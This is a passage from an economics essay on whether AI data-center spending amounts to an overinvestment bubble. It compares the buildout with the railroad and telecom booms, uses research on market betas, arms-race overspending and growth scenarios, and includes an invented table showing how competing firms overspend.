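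Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railroad shares from 1830 to 1861 and internet-era shares from 1992 to 2005. They also explain why such a rise and fall looks predictable only afterward. While prices are rising, investors don't know whether the economy will adopt the technology. Economists looking back usually study the technologies that succeeded, whose risk spread to the whole economy.

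Some recent evidence fits this account. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the beta of listed data center landlords rose from about 0.5 to about 1 in recent years. This means that when the whole market moves by 1 percent, their shares now tend to move by about 1 percent, up from about 0.5 percent. This could be partly because AI companies now make up more of the market, but he found that the landlords' shares also move more closely with those of companies outside AI. Data centers have become a less effective way to spread risk, as the model predicts for a technology that the economy is adopting.

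In Wachter and Wachter's model, the possibility of further AI booms adds about 3 percentage points to the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. An increase that large would lower share prices a good deal unless expected profits also rose.

A fall in AI share prices would therefore not prove that the data centers were a mistake. But Pástor and Veronesi's explanation covers only part of what happened in telecom, where the glut also drove down carriers' prices.

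### Why rivals may build too much

Companies can also build too much even when each makes a sensible decision. As an invented example, suppose five companies compete for future profits worth $1,000 billion, and each can expect a share of the profits equal to its share of their total spending.

| What the companies spend, $ billion | One company's expected profits | Its gain after spending |
|---|---|---|
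| all five spend 160 | 200 | 40 |
| it cuts to 80, the others spend 160 | 111 | 31 |
| it raises to 240, the others spend 160 | 273 | 33 |
| all five spend 80 | 200 | 120 |

When all five companies spend $160 billion each, none can increase its gain by changing only its own spending. If all five halved their spending, each would gain three times as much, but that agreement would be hard to keep because any one company could raise its gain from $120 billion to about $173 billion by going back to $160 billion while the other four stayed at $80 billion.

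Spending in this example only moves profits from one company to another. Real data centers also do useful work, so some of the investment is worthwhile. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, estimates how much of it is. The paper models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue, using numbers based on company accounts and disclosed deals.

He finds that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. The ratio rises to around three when demand is less elastic, because a new data center then takes more of its business from existing ones and adds less new use.

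If the same ratios applied to Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 3.63 percent of GDP a year, the best level of investment would be about 2.4 percent, or 1.2 percent if demand is less elastic. Since 2.4 percent is still slightly above the railroads' average, this estimate implies that one of the largest buildouts in American history could be justified for AI even if the forecast investment is too high.

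The race also makes a crash more likely and more costly. Companies commit money before they know how much customers will pay, because they want to get ahead of their rivals. If revenue disappoints, those with large debts may have to sell their chips. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which would probably be short of money too, so chip prices would fall sharply. The companies also own stakes in one another, so the failure of one could spread to others, especially if a few companies are at the center of most deals.

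Rungcharoenkitkul also finds that larger booms end in deeper busts. This is compatible with the record of the highways and telecom, because his model compares larger and smaller versions of the same race. The highway program was not a race, since no state could profit by finishing its interstates before its neighbors. Size may therefore matter a lot among competing companies that borrow, even though it is a poor predictor of busts across different kinds of booms.

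His estimate assumes that a few winners will take most of the revenue. If many AI companies could earn good profits side by side, each would have less reason to outspend the others. But companies will race as long as they believe the market is winner-take-most, whether or not they are right. DeLong's *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences of the AI-Infrastructure* quotes a remark from the Financial Times that Microsoft and Amazon were "gobbling up everything" because of that belief.

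Brad DeLong, an economic historian, thinks fear explains much of the spending. Technology companies remember how the iPhone ruined Nokia and BlackBerry, and worry that chatbots will do the same to their products. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people may see fewer of them if a chatbot answers their questions directly.

A company may therefore spend $100 billion on AI to protect profits it already has. This can make sense for its shareholders even if AI brings in little new revenue, so comparing AI revenue with AI spending understates what the companies think they are getting. Society gains much less, because the company may only be keeping customers whom another company would have served just as well. DeLong wrote in August 2025, when he saw few products that could justify the cost, and AI revenue has grown enormously since then.

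### Is AI different?

Optimists have good reasons to think AI will turn out better than the railroads or telecom did. The hyperscalers can pay for most of their data centers from their existing businesses. Customers already pay for AI, and computing capacity was scarce in the first half of 2026. AI might also make the whole economy grow faster, which would increase the income available to pay for it.

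The hyperscalers' wealth protects their lenders, but it doesn't prevent overbuilding. A railroad in 1873 had to stop building when it could no longer sell bonds, while a hyperscaler can continue for years after outside investors lose confidence. The eventual glut could therefore be larger, even if fewer companies go bankrupt.

Demand was real in the earlier booms too. The railroads that failed in 1893 were carrying freight, and internet traffic kept growing after the telecom crash. Today's shortage of AI computing capacity is a better sign than the unused "dark" fiber of 2001, but it doesn't show whether customers will need four times as much capacity in 2032.

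If AI's possible effect on growth is real, it is the biggest difference from the earlier booms. Wachter and Wachter estimate that long-run growth could average around 7 percent a year, though with a lot of risk. At that rate, the economy would be about 60 percent larger after ten years than at 2 percent growth, and AI investment that looks excessive today could be easy to afford.

But Wachter and Wachter infer AI's productivity from how much the hyperscalers invest, and a race would inflate that investment. If a third of the investment is excess, as Rungcharoenkitkul's lower ratio implies, the productivity gain in their equation shrinks from 2.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. With his higher ratio, it shrinks to about 1.2-fold. The spending is then much weaker evidence that AI will transform the economy.

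Faster growth also might not help the investors who paid for it. Most of the country's gains from railroads went to people who didn't own railroad stocks or bonds. If AI companies compete as hard as the railroads did, most of the gains from AI could go to their customers.

In some ways, AI looks worse than the earlier booms. Kshirsagar argues that after the railroad, electricity and telecom busts, society kept benefiting from what investors had paid for, but that this may not happen with AI. The short life of AI chips is a good reason to take that risk seriously.

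It may also be hard to recognize an AI glut while it is forming. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin, points out that AI raises both demand and supply, which makes it harder for central banks to judge the state of the economy. Strong growth could come from companies using AI productively, or simply from building more data centers. Investors in the 1990s had a similar problem when they mistook the capacity of UUNet's lines for the traffic on them.
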